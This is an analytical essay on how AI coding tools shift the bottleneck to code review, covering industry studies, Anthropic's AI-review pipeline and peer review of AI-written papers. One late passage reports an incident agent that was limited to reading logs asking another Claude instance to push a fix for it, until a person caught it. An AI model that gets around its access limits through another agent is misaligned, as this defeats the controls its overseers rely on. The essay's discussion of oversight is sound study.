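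### More code than finished work

AI assistants, which suggest code as developers type or answer questions in a chat, had small effects, with 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests. Only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These averages include developers who didn't use the tools, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

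Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that teams resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. Teams resolve these once the code is running for users. Neither count rose by a statistically detectable amount, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The predicted time an engineer would need for the average task did not change, so bigger tasks do not explain the result.

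The paper's November revision uses newer data. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Data until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code, with agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests, with agents | +23% | +35.7% |
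| Finished tasks, with agents | No detectable change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for finished tasks is above the ceiling from August. Better agents, heavier use and the change in the sample could all have contributed. Finished tasks still rose less than half as much as pull requests. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive, it's making them busier* reports an even wider gap, with 741% more code leading to only 20% more releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* attributes such gaps to the work people still do after coding.

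### The review bottleneck

Much of that later work is review. In the November revision, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revisions.

Chen and Stratton explain this with a model in which software needs coding and reviewing, and AI affects both the quality of code and the speed of writing it. In a simplified example, a team has 40 hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review, so the team finishes ten changes. If AI halves the writing time, the team finishes 16. If the AI-written changes also take an hour and a half each to review, the team finishes about 13, and its reviewing time doubles from 10 to 20 hours. Even if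 writing took no time, reviewing would limit the team to about 27 changes.

The records show a similar shift in engineers' time. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. In the August version, adopting agents had no detectable effect on employment, so the same staff seem to have done the extra reviewing.

They also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The first scenario assumes, pessimistically, that AI reviewers won't speed up review. Already 79.1% of the firms have them, although people still do most of the reviewing and write most of the comments.

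New hires can't quickly relieve the review bottleneck. Engineers who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. Developers who delegate their coding to AI seem to understand the code less well, so a firm may be producing more code while training fewer people to review it.

### What a longer review means

A longer review with more comments could mean that reviewers are being more careful, that the code is worse, or that it is harder to follow. In the simple model, a reviewer reports d × h defects per change, where d is the number present and h is the share found. Company records contain only d × h, so if it rises by a third, the code may contain a third more defects, or reviewers may be finding a larger share of the same number.

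Larger changes explain little of the 58.5% increase in how long reviews lasted at these firms. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average change grew by only about 6%. Extra time spent reviewing may not explain much of the increase either. If the estimate of review labor covers all the time people spent reviewing, labor per pull request also rose by only about 6%. Most of the increase may therefore be time when nobody was reading, for example while a reviewer worked on something else or the author made revisions.

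The best evidence on defects is that bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and if anything fell slightly. If pull requests per developer rose by 35.7%, each pull request led to about 26% fewer reported bugs. If nothing else had changed, reviewers who used to catch half the defects would have to catch about 63% to produce that drop. But AI-written code could also contain fewer defects, contrary to what Chen and Stratton's model assumes, or AI reviewers and tests could be catching more defects before people read the code.

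Woodruff argued that most teams approve AI-written code without really checking it, but withdrew the claim after reading the revision the next day. Woodruff now thinks pull requests rose much more than finished work because reviewers catch bad changes and send them back. That is plausible, but part of the gap may also come from changes still waiting in the queue, or from developers splitting work into more pull requests.

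Woodruff cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages. The paper has no data on incidents, but one of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits. That engineer's company now requires senior approval for all AI-generated code.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

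Reviewers at another company responded differently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company had labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

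He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept growing with use. The company approached its target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger and more often contained features or bug fixes, so the increase did not come just from developers splitting up their work.

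The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. But at Chen and Stratton's firms, reviewers commented more. The heavier load could explain the difference. The target could too, because it rewarded merged pull requests and objections delay merges. AI reviewers may also have left people with less to add.

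The share of changes that developers reverted stayed flat, as did later fixes. This is somewhat reassuring, but with twice as many pull requests per developer, a constant share means about twice as many reverts. Developers also revert only the problems they notice, so reverts are weak evidence about defects that nobody has found. The firm gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits, and He and colleagues think its gains are closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

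### Honeycomb and Trellis

In *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, reports on its effort to double its productivity. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. By June 2026, at least 82.6% of new lines of code had some AI attribution. A person still approves every change, including those from an agent that writes and commits code by itself.

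Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. It concludes that incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes, which it estimates rose to about 2.5 times the old level. This fits the two quarters combined, when incidents averaged 2.3 times the 2024 level. But incidents per change were about 30% below the 2024 rate in the first quarter and about 15% above it in the second, although the pace of merging had barely changed. Some changes from the first quarter may not have failed until the second, and two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

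Honeycomb has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database. It credits safeguards that limit the damage from any one mistake, and it now aims to keep incidents easy to contain rather than hold their number constant. Its reviewers may be catching as large a share of defects as before, but its engineers now handle nearly three times as many incidents as in 2024, and the company acknowledges that the volume has strained its teams.

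Honeycomb is also unusual. It cites a study of about 400 companies by the analytics firm DX, in which AI use rose by 65% but pull requests rose by only about 8%. Its founders moved engineers toward new products in January 2026, shortly before its use of AI rose sharply, and Honeycomb says it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. If many firms made similar changes around the time they adopted AI, Chen and Stratton's estimates would be biased.

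Trellis, which has only four developers, compared the months from June to November 2025 with those after it adopted Anthropic's coding agent in December. Merged pull requests rose 55%, from 178 to 277 a month, while comments from human reviewers rose only 19%. Comments per pull request reviewed by a person went from 0.89 to 0.84, a difference that could be chance. Trellis concludes that output grew without making reviewing harder.

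However, its figures also imply that people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. Comments per merged pull request, counting the unreviewed ones, fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Dividing these by the comments per reviewed pull request gives a reviewed share of about 75% before and 61% after. People reviewed about 34 of the 99 additional pull requests each month. Trellis says the unreviewed changes were mostly low-risk, such as documentation and internal tools. If so, reviewing a smaller share may have done little harm, but the post gives no bug or incident counts to confirm this.

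Automated reviewers now write about half of all review comments at Trellis, up from 31%. The company sorted 1,317 changes requested by its human reviewers over 13 months by the simplest method that could have caught each problem. Conventional tools such as style checkers could have caught 11%, and an AI reviewer perhaps another 55%. The remaining 34% needed a person because they concerned matters such as new designs, the purpose of a change or knowledge of the business. The 55% is an upper limit, since an AI reviewer won't catch every problem it is capable of catching.

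Honeycomb's post also repeats figures from Intercom, a customer-service software company that lets AI approve some code changes without a person. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. As Honeycomb notes, people may be left with the harder changes, so the comparison doesn't show that AI writes safer code. Intercom's downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while it doubled how often it released code. The downtime figure covers all changes, so it is stronger evidence that automatic approval did no serious harm there.

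### Faros's before-and-after comparison

The most alarming figures come from Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest AI use.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
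| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for the first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |

Faros gives the exact review times in *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* Faros also found that incidents per pull request had more than tripled, and that teams with strong engineering practices did no better than others.

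This method has no comparison group. Teams tended to use AI least at the start of the two years and most at the end, so anything else that changed in the meantime, such as layoffs or better tracking of bugs, counts as an effect of AI. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, shows how misleading this can be. Among 669 developers in 103 open-source projects, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. (Undisclosed AI use in those projects could hide part of its effect.)

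Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't tell how many did not change. Large percentages can also come from small numbers. A median review that took an hour would now take about five and a half, most of which could be waiting. If the increase in unreviewed merges refers to their number and not their share, it is smaller than it sounds, because total merges grew too. A team that used to merge 20% of its changes without review would now merge about 23% that way.

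Others can also introduce errors when they repeat Faros's figures. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports the bug figure as a defect rate that rose "from 9% to 54%", but in Faros's own report 54% is the increase in bugs per developer. The essay does warn that Faros sells products to companies with this problem.

Reviews got longer in both Faros's data and Chen and Stratton's, but Faros found 54% more bugs per developer, while Chen and Stratton found no significant change. Both used data from analytics platforms, so the difference may come from the method or from the companies in each sample. Chen and Stratton's design at least controls for trends that affected every company, so it is better evidence of what AI caused.

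### Surveys of throughput and instability

DORA, a Google research program that surveys software professionals every year, has also linked AI use to less stable software. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (how much software teams deliver and how quickly) and 7.2% lower stability. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI now improves throughput but often reduces stability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was unsurprising that throughput improved before stability, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to put stability second.

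According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a modelled rise in the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure, from 5% to 6%. That is a fifth more failures per release, before counting any extra releases. The post also attributes to DORA a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. The 242% figure matches Faros's, so it is probably not independent confirmation. The two incident figures also can't describe the same teams unless those teams' pull requests fell by more than half, and Faros found that pull requests rose.

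DORA concluded in 2025 that strong engineering practices protect companies from the downsides of AI, but Faros disputes this. Faros argues that surveys measure how people feel about their work, and that feelings change long after review queues and incidents do. METR's first trial did show that developers misjudge their own speed. But Faros's evidence has no comparison group, so it doesn't settle the question. Honeycomb and Trellis both credit their practices with keeping quality up, though neither can show what would have happened without them.

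*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review to companies with this bottleneck, sponsored the survey.

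Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This measures confidence rather than comprehension, though the experiments suggest the doubts are reasonable. 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and 14% said they have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

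## How AI laboratories review code their models write

Companies that build AI models use them to write much of their own software, and review has become a bottleneck there too. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reports that writing code rarely slows it down and that the bottlenecks are now verification, code review and security. Anthropic has described its response in detail, but it sells both the agent and the AI reviewer it writes about, so its figures deserve the same caution as those from CodeRabbit and Faros.

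### How much code the models write

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 75% in April 2026.

These percentages depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not traced to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. Google's "new code" may mean something different, so the numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

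The share of lines a model wrote is also a weak measure of who did the work. A model that writes 300 lines where an engineer would write 200 raises its share without doing more work. The percentage also doesn't show who decided what to build or whether anyone read the code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The baseline is also unclear, because the same article elsewhere compares current output with output from 2021 to 2025. Lines per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and rose during 2025, so the multiple should be somewhat smaller against the longer period.

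The two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day before and merges 800 now, with 80% attributed to Claude, the other 160 lines exceed the engineer's entire former output. Engineers presumably don't type more code than they used to, so either Claude's true share is nearer 90% or much of the remainder is also machine-generated.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with early access to Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The poll therefore shows little more than that many respondents believed their gains were large.

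A reviewer who tried to read everything would have eight times as much to read, even if half of it were padding. The pace has also kept rising in Anthropic's main shared codebase, from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*.

### The path of a change

The Claude Code team keeps its program in a separate codebase, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. Wang describes the path of a typical change:

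1. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which is a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context, meaning that it has not seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code.
2. Once the pull request is open, automated checks run on every platform the program supports. A failure blocks the merge.
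3. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate AI review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody.
6. A merge queue applies the change to the newest version of the code and runs the checks again, since two changes that work separately can fail together.
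7. After the merge, the change sits behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users who have chosen the latest version, then everyone else. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, and can switch off the flag, repair the code or revert it.

Some parts of the program always need a person's approval, and an AI's approval never counts as a person's. These parts include billing, the updater and the files that configure the automated checks, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's critique of the process (paddo, 2026).

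Wang's team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, without more reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, who may also have told Claude what to write. In that case no other person reviews the change, which Agarwal and colleagues found was true of 40% of agent-written pull requests in open-source projects. The team measures progress by the number of human approvals and comments per pull request and by how long each one waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents to check that it is saving people's time, not just moving work from reviewing to repairing.

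Tests matter more in this system than in ordinary review, because agents use them to show that their work is right. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests above all. These carry out a whole task as a user would, such as putting an item in a cart and paying for it. A change can pass tests of individual functions and still break the feature. Osmani also recommends property tests. The test's author states something that must always be true, for example that decoding an encoded file returns the original, and a program tries thousands of inputs, looking for one that proves it false.

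An agent's tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. Property tests only partly solve this problem, because the agent doesn't choose the inputs but may well choose the property. The faulty assertion about has_close_elements in Kaufman and Murali's experiment is a property of this kind. If random inputs had made it fail, someone would still have had to work out whether the function or the assertion was wrong.

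### Fifty rounds overnight

Neither an AI author nor an AI reviewer gets tired, so they can go through many rounds of review. One of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty in a single night. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. An old program usually has more old faults to find, and each repair adds new code to review, so the loop can go on for a long time.

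The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A cap like this can also cut off useful work. paddo, whose own AI tools have no such limit, had a pull request about refunds in which each new round of review found more bugs. Many were real, though fixes from the previous round may have introduced some of them.

Attention to old code is useful in moderation. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced a version of the internal reviewer as a product, describes a change to the open-source storage software TrueNAS where the reviewer found an existing bug in adjacent code. The bug silently erased stored encryption keys at every sync. A person reading only the change would probably not have looked there.

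### More merges, fewer reverts per merge

From June to September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share of them it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The company that He and colleagues studied also doubled its pull requests, but its reverted share stayed flat.

The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merged pull requests grew by a factor M and the reverted share fell by a fraction f, then

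reverts in September / reverts in June = M × (1 − f)

At the exact thresholds Wang gives, total reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The true values lie beyond both thresholds and have opposite effects on the total, so the actual change could be above or below 20%.

| Growth in merged pull requests | Share reverted falls by 40% | Falls by 45% | Falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +20% | +10% | no change |
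| 2.25 times | +35% | +24% | +13% |
| 2.5 times | +50% | +38% | +25% |

Because merges at least doubled, the total number of reverts can have fallen only if the share of merges reverted fell by more than half. A team whose share had halved would probably have reported it, so the number of reverts most likely stayed level or rose somewhat. The total is what affects users, as in the escaped-defects model, although a revert doesn't harm them if only Anthropic's employees were using the change.

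Reverts don't capture every bad change, because the team can also switch off a change's flag or fix the code. If the team put more changes behind flags over the summer, the reverted share would have fallen without any improvement in the code. Faults also take time to surface, and the figures appeared on October 15, only weeks after the last changes they cover. Several things probably changed at once, including the models, the tests and the AI reviewers, so the decline can't be credited to any one of them.

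An episode from earlier in the year shows how long some problems can go undiagnosed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints that Claude's answers had become worse to three changes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a faulty optimization that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to make it less wordy. The company had fixed all three problems by April 20 and, as of April 23, had been looking into the reports for about a month. At least two of the changes were deliberate, so a reviewer looking for coding errors could have correctly approved them and users would still have received worse answers.

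### What the AI reviewers catch

Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on past changes to claude.ai, its chat website, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had already passed whatever human review and testing the company had at the time, so a third is an estimate of what AI review adds to those checks. The other two-thirds would still have reached users.

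The retrospective test may overestimate how well the agents catch new bugs. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's review agents can look up information about past incidents. If the agents in the test had that information, they may have recognized some bugs from the record. The Claude Code team's method for improving its reviewer has a similar problem. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score goes up. This is a sensible way to avoid making the reviewer worse, but after many rounds of tuning against the same incidents, the score will be a less reliable guide to how the reviewer handles new ones.

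The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found 72% of the bugs when working alone, compared with a third in Anthropic's test. The gap probably reflects differences in the bugs as much as differences in the reviewers. Bugs that cause incidents at a company with good engineers have already got past several checks, which catch the easy ones. A team that wants to know what an AI reviewer would add to its process should test it on bugs that got past that process, as Anthropic did.

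Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using its AI reviewer on nearly all of them. The reviewer reported issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per change, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. The earlier 16% suggests that human review at the company was often light. Anthropic says its customers also report that their developers are overstretched and skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

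Engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this figure doesn't count any incorrect findings they ignored instead of marking. In open-source projects, Zhong and colleagues judged 29% of a sample of unadopted AI suggestions to be wrong. Part of the difference between the two figures is likely real, because the reviewer's agents must back each finding with a proof before they post it.

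An AI reviewer's settings also affect how much it finds. Users of the current version choose an effort level, and at the lowest level they see only the highest-confidence findings. When the product launched, a review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. At that price, an outside customer with 30,000 changes a day would pay at least $450,000 a day to review them all. A company under pressure to save money could still have AI review every change but catch fewer problems by lowering the effort level.

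Anthropic has better ways to measure that rate. Clinton describes a trial period in which a person must approve a new AI reviewer's comments, and attempts by the security team to slip malicious changes past these reviewers. The attempts could yield a detection rate, as planted defects do in the experiments on human reviewers, but Clinton gives no results from them.

### One model family reviewing itself

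The most pointed criticism of this process is that Claude does all the AI reviewing. paddo argues that votes from copies of one model are not independent, because if one copy can't recognize a bug, the others will miss it too.

Voting removes false alarms, but it can't recover bugs that every agent missed, because agents vote only on bugs that other agents have reported. Running more bug-hunting agents on the same model helps only up to a point. Suppose a model finds 60% of bugs in one pass, and 30% of bugs are of kinds it never detects. Repeated passes will find at most 70%. If a different model also finds 60%, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's, one pass by each would find 84% in total.

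paddo has some evidence that models do have such fixed weaknesses. In repeated attempts at the same programming tasks, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs. These tests measured how models write code, though, and a model may recognize in review a mistake that it tends to make when writing.

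More direct evidence comes from paddo's own work between September 20 and October 27, 2026. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed the same change after Claude. It found at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real in 45 of them, and a serious one in 29. The serious bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out, and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

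paddo calls the numbers a signal and not a benchmark, for good reasons. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so the second model may have found bugs that did not exist when Claude looked. Claude's reviews also ran at medium effort, with nothing like the full process at Anthropic.

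The 29 cases don't show whether a different model helps more than a second review by Claude would, because any second reader finds some bugs that the first missed by chance. An experiment could test this by giving each change a second review from either the same model or a different one, chosen at random. Until someone does that, the argument from shared blind spots is plausible but unproven, though adding a different model is cheap enough that a team need not wait for proof.

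Clinton had earlier defended the company's approach, claiming that its review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has its own narrow task. Separate tasks and fresh contexts do help against some shared errors. An agent that hasn't seen the author's reasoning won't inherit a mistake from it, and one that looks only for security flaws won't divide its effort. But the agents would still share whatever the model learned, or failed to learn, in training, and Clinton offers no data showing otherwise.

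*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains how users can tell Anthropic's agent to read comments from additional bots, which could include another company's reviewer. Claude checks each comment against the code. This deals with most false alarms, but it also means Claude makes the final decision about bugs it may be poor at recognizing.

Some of Anthropic's evidence that Claude's code is improving also relies on Claude's judgment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another instance of Claude judging success. Many employees also thought Claude's code had improved, from worse than human-written code in late 2025 to about as good by mid-2026, but they don't all agree.

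### Changes that no person reads

Anthropic's policy on approving code changes has changed quickly. When it launched its reviewer as a product, it wrote that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By October 2026, the Claude Code team's classifier could let a change merge with no human approval. In November, Osmani described a set of agents for customers that includes one for approvals, still in a test version. Developers can also type a command that opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings that Claude judges valid. The command then watches the pull request for up to seven days, dealing with failed checks and comments. People still set the conditions for merging. When the command saves a developer's pending edits, it leaves out the files that hold the rules for the AI, so a change to those rules needs a deliberate step by a person.

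The best available test of merging code without human review comes from Vercel, a web hosting company rather than an AI laboratory. Vercel used a classifier to identify low-risk pull requests and let some of them skip review. According to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Vercel reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and 2 of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed. Rollbacks of released versions fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week.

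Two reverts are too few to show that skipping review was better, or even equally good. If review made no difference, both would be in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. The confidence interval for the revert rate of unreviewed changes extends to 0.6%, which is above the 0.39% in the reviewed group but below Vercel's limit of 1%. The result does support the company's narrower conclusion that it can skip review for these changes at little risk, at least as measured by reverts. It also depends on the classifier, which correctly rated as high-risk the one change whose rollback was tied to an incident. A person had reviewed and approved that change.

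Anthropic also has people review a sample of its automated approvals, weighted toward the riskier ones, and logs the reasoning behind every approval. Such audits need to be large to measure how often defects get through. Suppose 1 in 200 automatically approved changes contains a serious defect, and auditors find half of the defects in what they read, as reviewers did in the experiments before AI. An audit of 300 changes would then find nothing almost half the time. At Anthropic's volume, 300 changes is about 1% of a day's total, so by auditing that many each day the company could learn its true rate of serious defects within weeks.

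Human approval has also stopped a problem that no bug-hunting agent was looking for. Clinton describes an AI agent that investigates incidents and is allowed to read logs and write reports but not change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another instance of Claude over the company's chat system and asked it to push a fix. A person caught this at review. Clinton concluded that limits must apply to what an agent can access and do, because instructions alone had not been enough. The case is also relevant to whether agents can be relied on to check each other, because this one asked another to help it get around its limits.

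### A codebase nobody fully understands

Wang says code review has two purposes, finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code, and writes mainly about the first. On shared understanding, InfoQ reports that the team believes nobody has or needs a complete mental model of Claude Code.

The first half of that claim was already true before AI, when no one could keep a whole million-line program in mind. Teams managed because someone understood each part, and at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, those people did most of the reviewing.

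The second half is harder to accept, because the process still depends on certain people understanding certain parts of the code. The one or two people who must approve a change to billing need to know how billing works. They would once have learned much of this by writing earlier changes or reviewing a colleague's. If Claude wrote those changes and the classifier let the minor ones through unread, the approvers know less than their predecessors did when they have to review a risky change. The comprehension experiments found that people who handed their coding to an agent understood the result less well, even when it was their own small program.

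Claude can explain the code to the people approving it, and that may be enough for many questions. But participants in Kaufman and Murali's study were no better at judging AI-written assertions when they had an exact explanation, and an approver who relies on Claude's account of a change that Claude wrote and reviewed has little independent basis for rejecting it. One of several employees Anthropic quotes anonymously describes good days when everything is automated, and others when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark proves little about the whole company, but it describes cognitive debt as an engineer would experience it.

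The measures Wang lists would be slow to show a decline in understanding. Approvals, comments and waiting times can all improve while it happens, and reverts and incidents rise only once something has gone wrong. The time engineers take to find the cause of each incident would be a more direct sign, particularly for faults that Claude can't diagnose for them.

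## Peer review of papers written with AI

A faulty software change usually causes a failure sooner or later, and companies can count the resulting reverts and incidents. A wrong result can sit in a journal for years without causing obvious trouble, so it is harder to tell whether peer reviewers now miss more errors than they used to. Even before AI, reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found only about a third of the planted errors.

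Reviewers also disagreed about which papers deserved publication. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). The conference accepted 22.7% of submissions overall, so committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 35%. In half of the disagreements, the first committee accepted the paper and the second rejected it, so

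share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejects = (0.23 / 2) / 0.227 ≈ 0.51

A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance by one committee is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### AI-written papers that passed review

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes and runs the code for experiments, and drafts the paper. In 2025, with the organizers' permission, its developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that one paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and that the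 other two scored too low. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

The workshop was not very selective, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% for the main conference (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). At that rate, three submissions of average quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). The developers had also picked three ideas from about 40, run each one several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

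The errors in the accepted paper are more informative than its scores. The developers examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which can make a model look better at handling new cases than it is. One figure caption misinterpreted the results, and another figure contradicted the paper's claim about which model did better. Neither of the two published reviews mentions these errors. Reviewers would have needed to read the code to find the overlap, but they could have found the problems with the figures from the paper alone.

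The developers also worried that readers would misunderstand the method, which penalized abrupt changes in the network's input representations, not in its internal "hidden" states. The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake when summarizing the paper, and reported being fairly confident. In the other published review, the reviewer chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Human-written papers get reviews like these too, so the episode is better evidence about workshop reviewing than about AI.

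Other AI-written papers have since been accepted. R&D World reports that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a paper by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a system for medical research had a paper accepted at ICAIS 2025, which accepted 36.8% of its 114 submissions.

The medical system's developers also ran a blind comparison in which ten experts rated 20 manuscripts, some written by the system and some by people who had published at well-known medical imaging and bioinformatics conferences. The AI-written papers scored about as well as the human-written ones. But the developers didn't plant any errors, so the scores don't measure how well the experts catch them. The AI's papers may have been as sound as the others, or their faults may not have been visible on the page.

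There is some evidence for the second explanation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which four of seven papers from automated research contained wrong or invented numbers. It also describes a test by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of cases with and without hidden flaws in the method. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With records of how the AI had done the work, they were right 81.5% of the time. If this holds generally, giving peer reviewers the code and logs would help more than asking them to read more carefully.

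### Authors who cannot explain their papers

Peer review assumes that at least the authors understand the work. In August 2026 Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, a chief editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested this on ten submissions that were due for rejection without review. He asked the authors to discuss their papers with him. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that he held these discussions for seven of the papers. For three, the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol stood for. In one paper, Shah found a major error in a main conclusion, and the author acknowledged it. Shah rejected all ten submissions.

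Shah chose from papers already headed for rejection, so three out of seven is not an estimate for submissions in general. An author's ignorance also doesn't prove that an AI wrote the paper. But this ignorance is consistent with the comprehension experiments, in which people who delegated their coding understood less of the result. When the authors haven't checked a paper, the reviewer may be the first person to read it critically.

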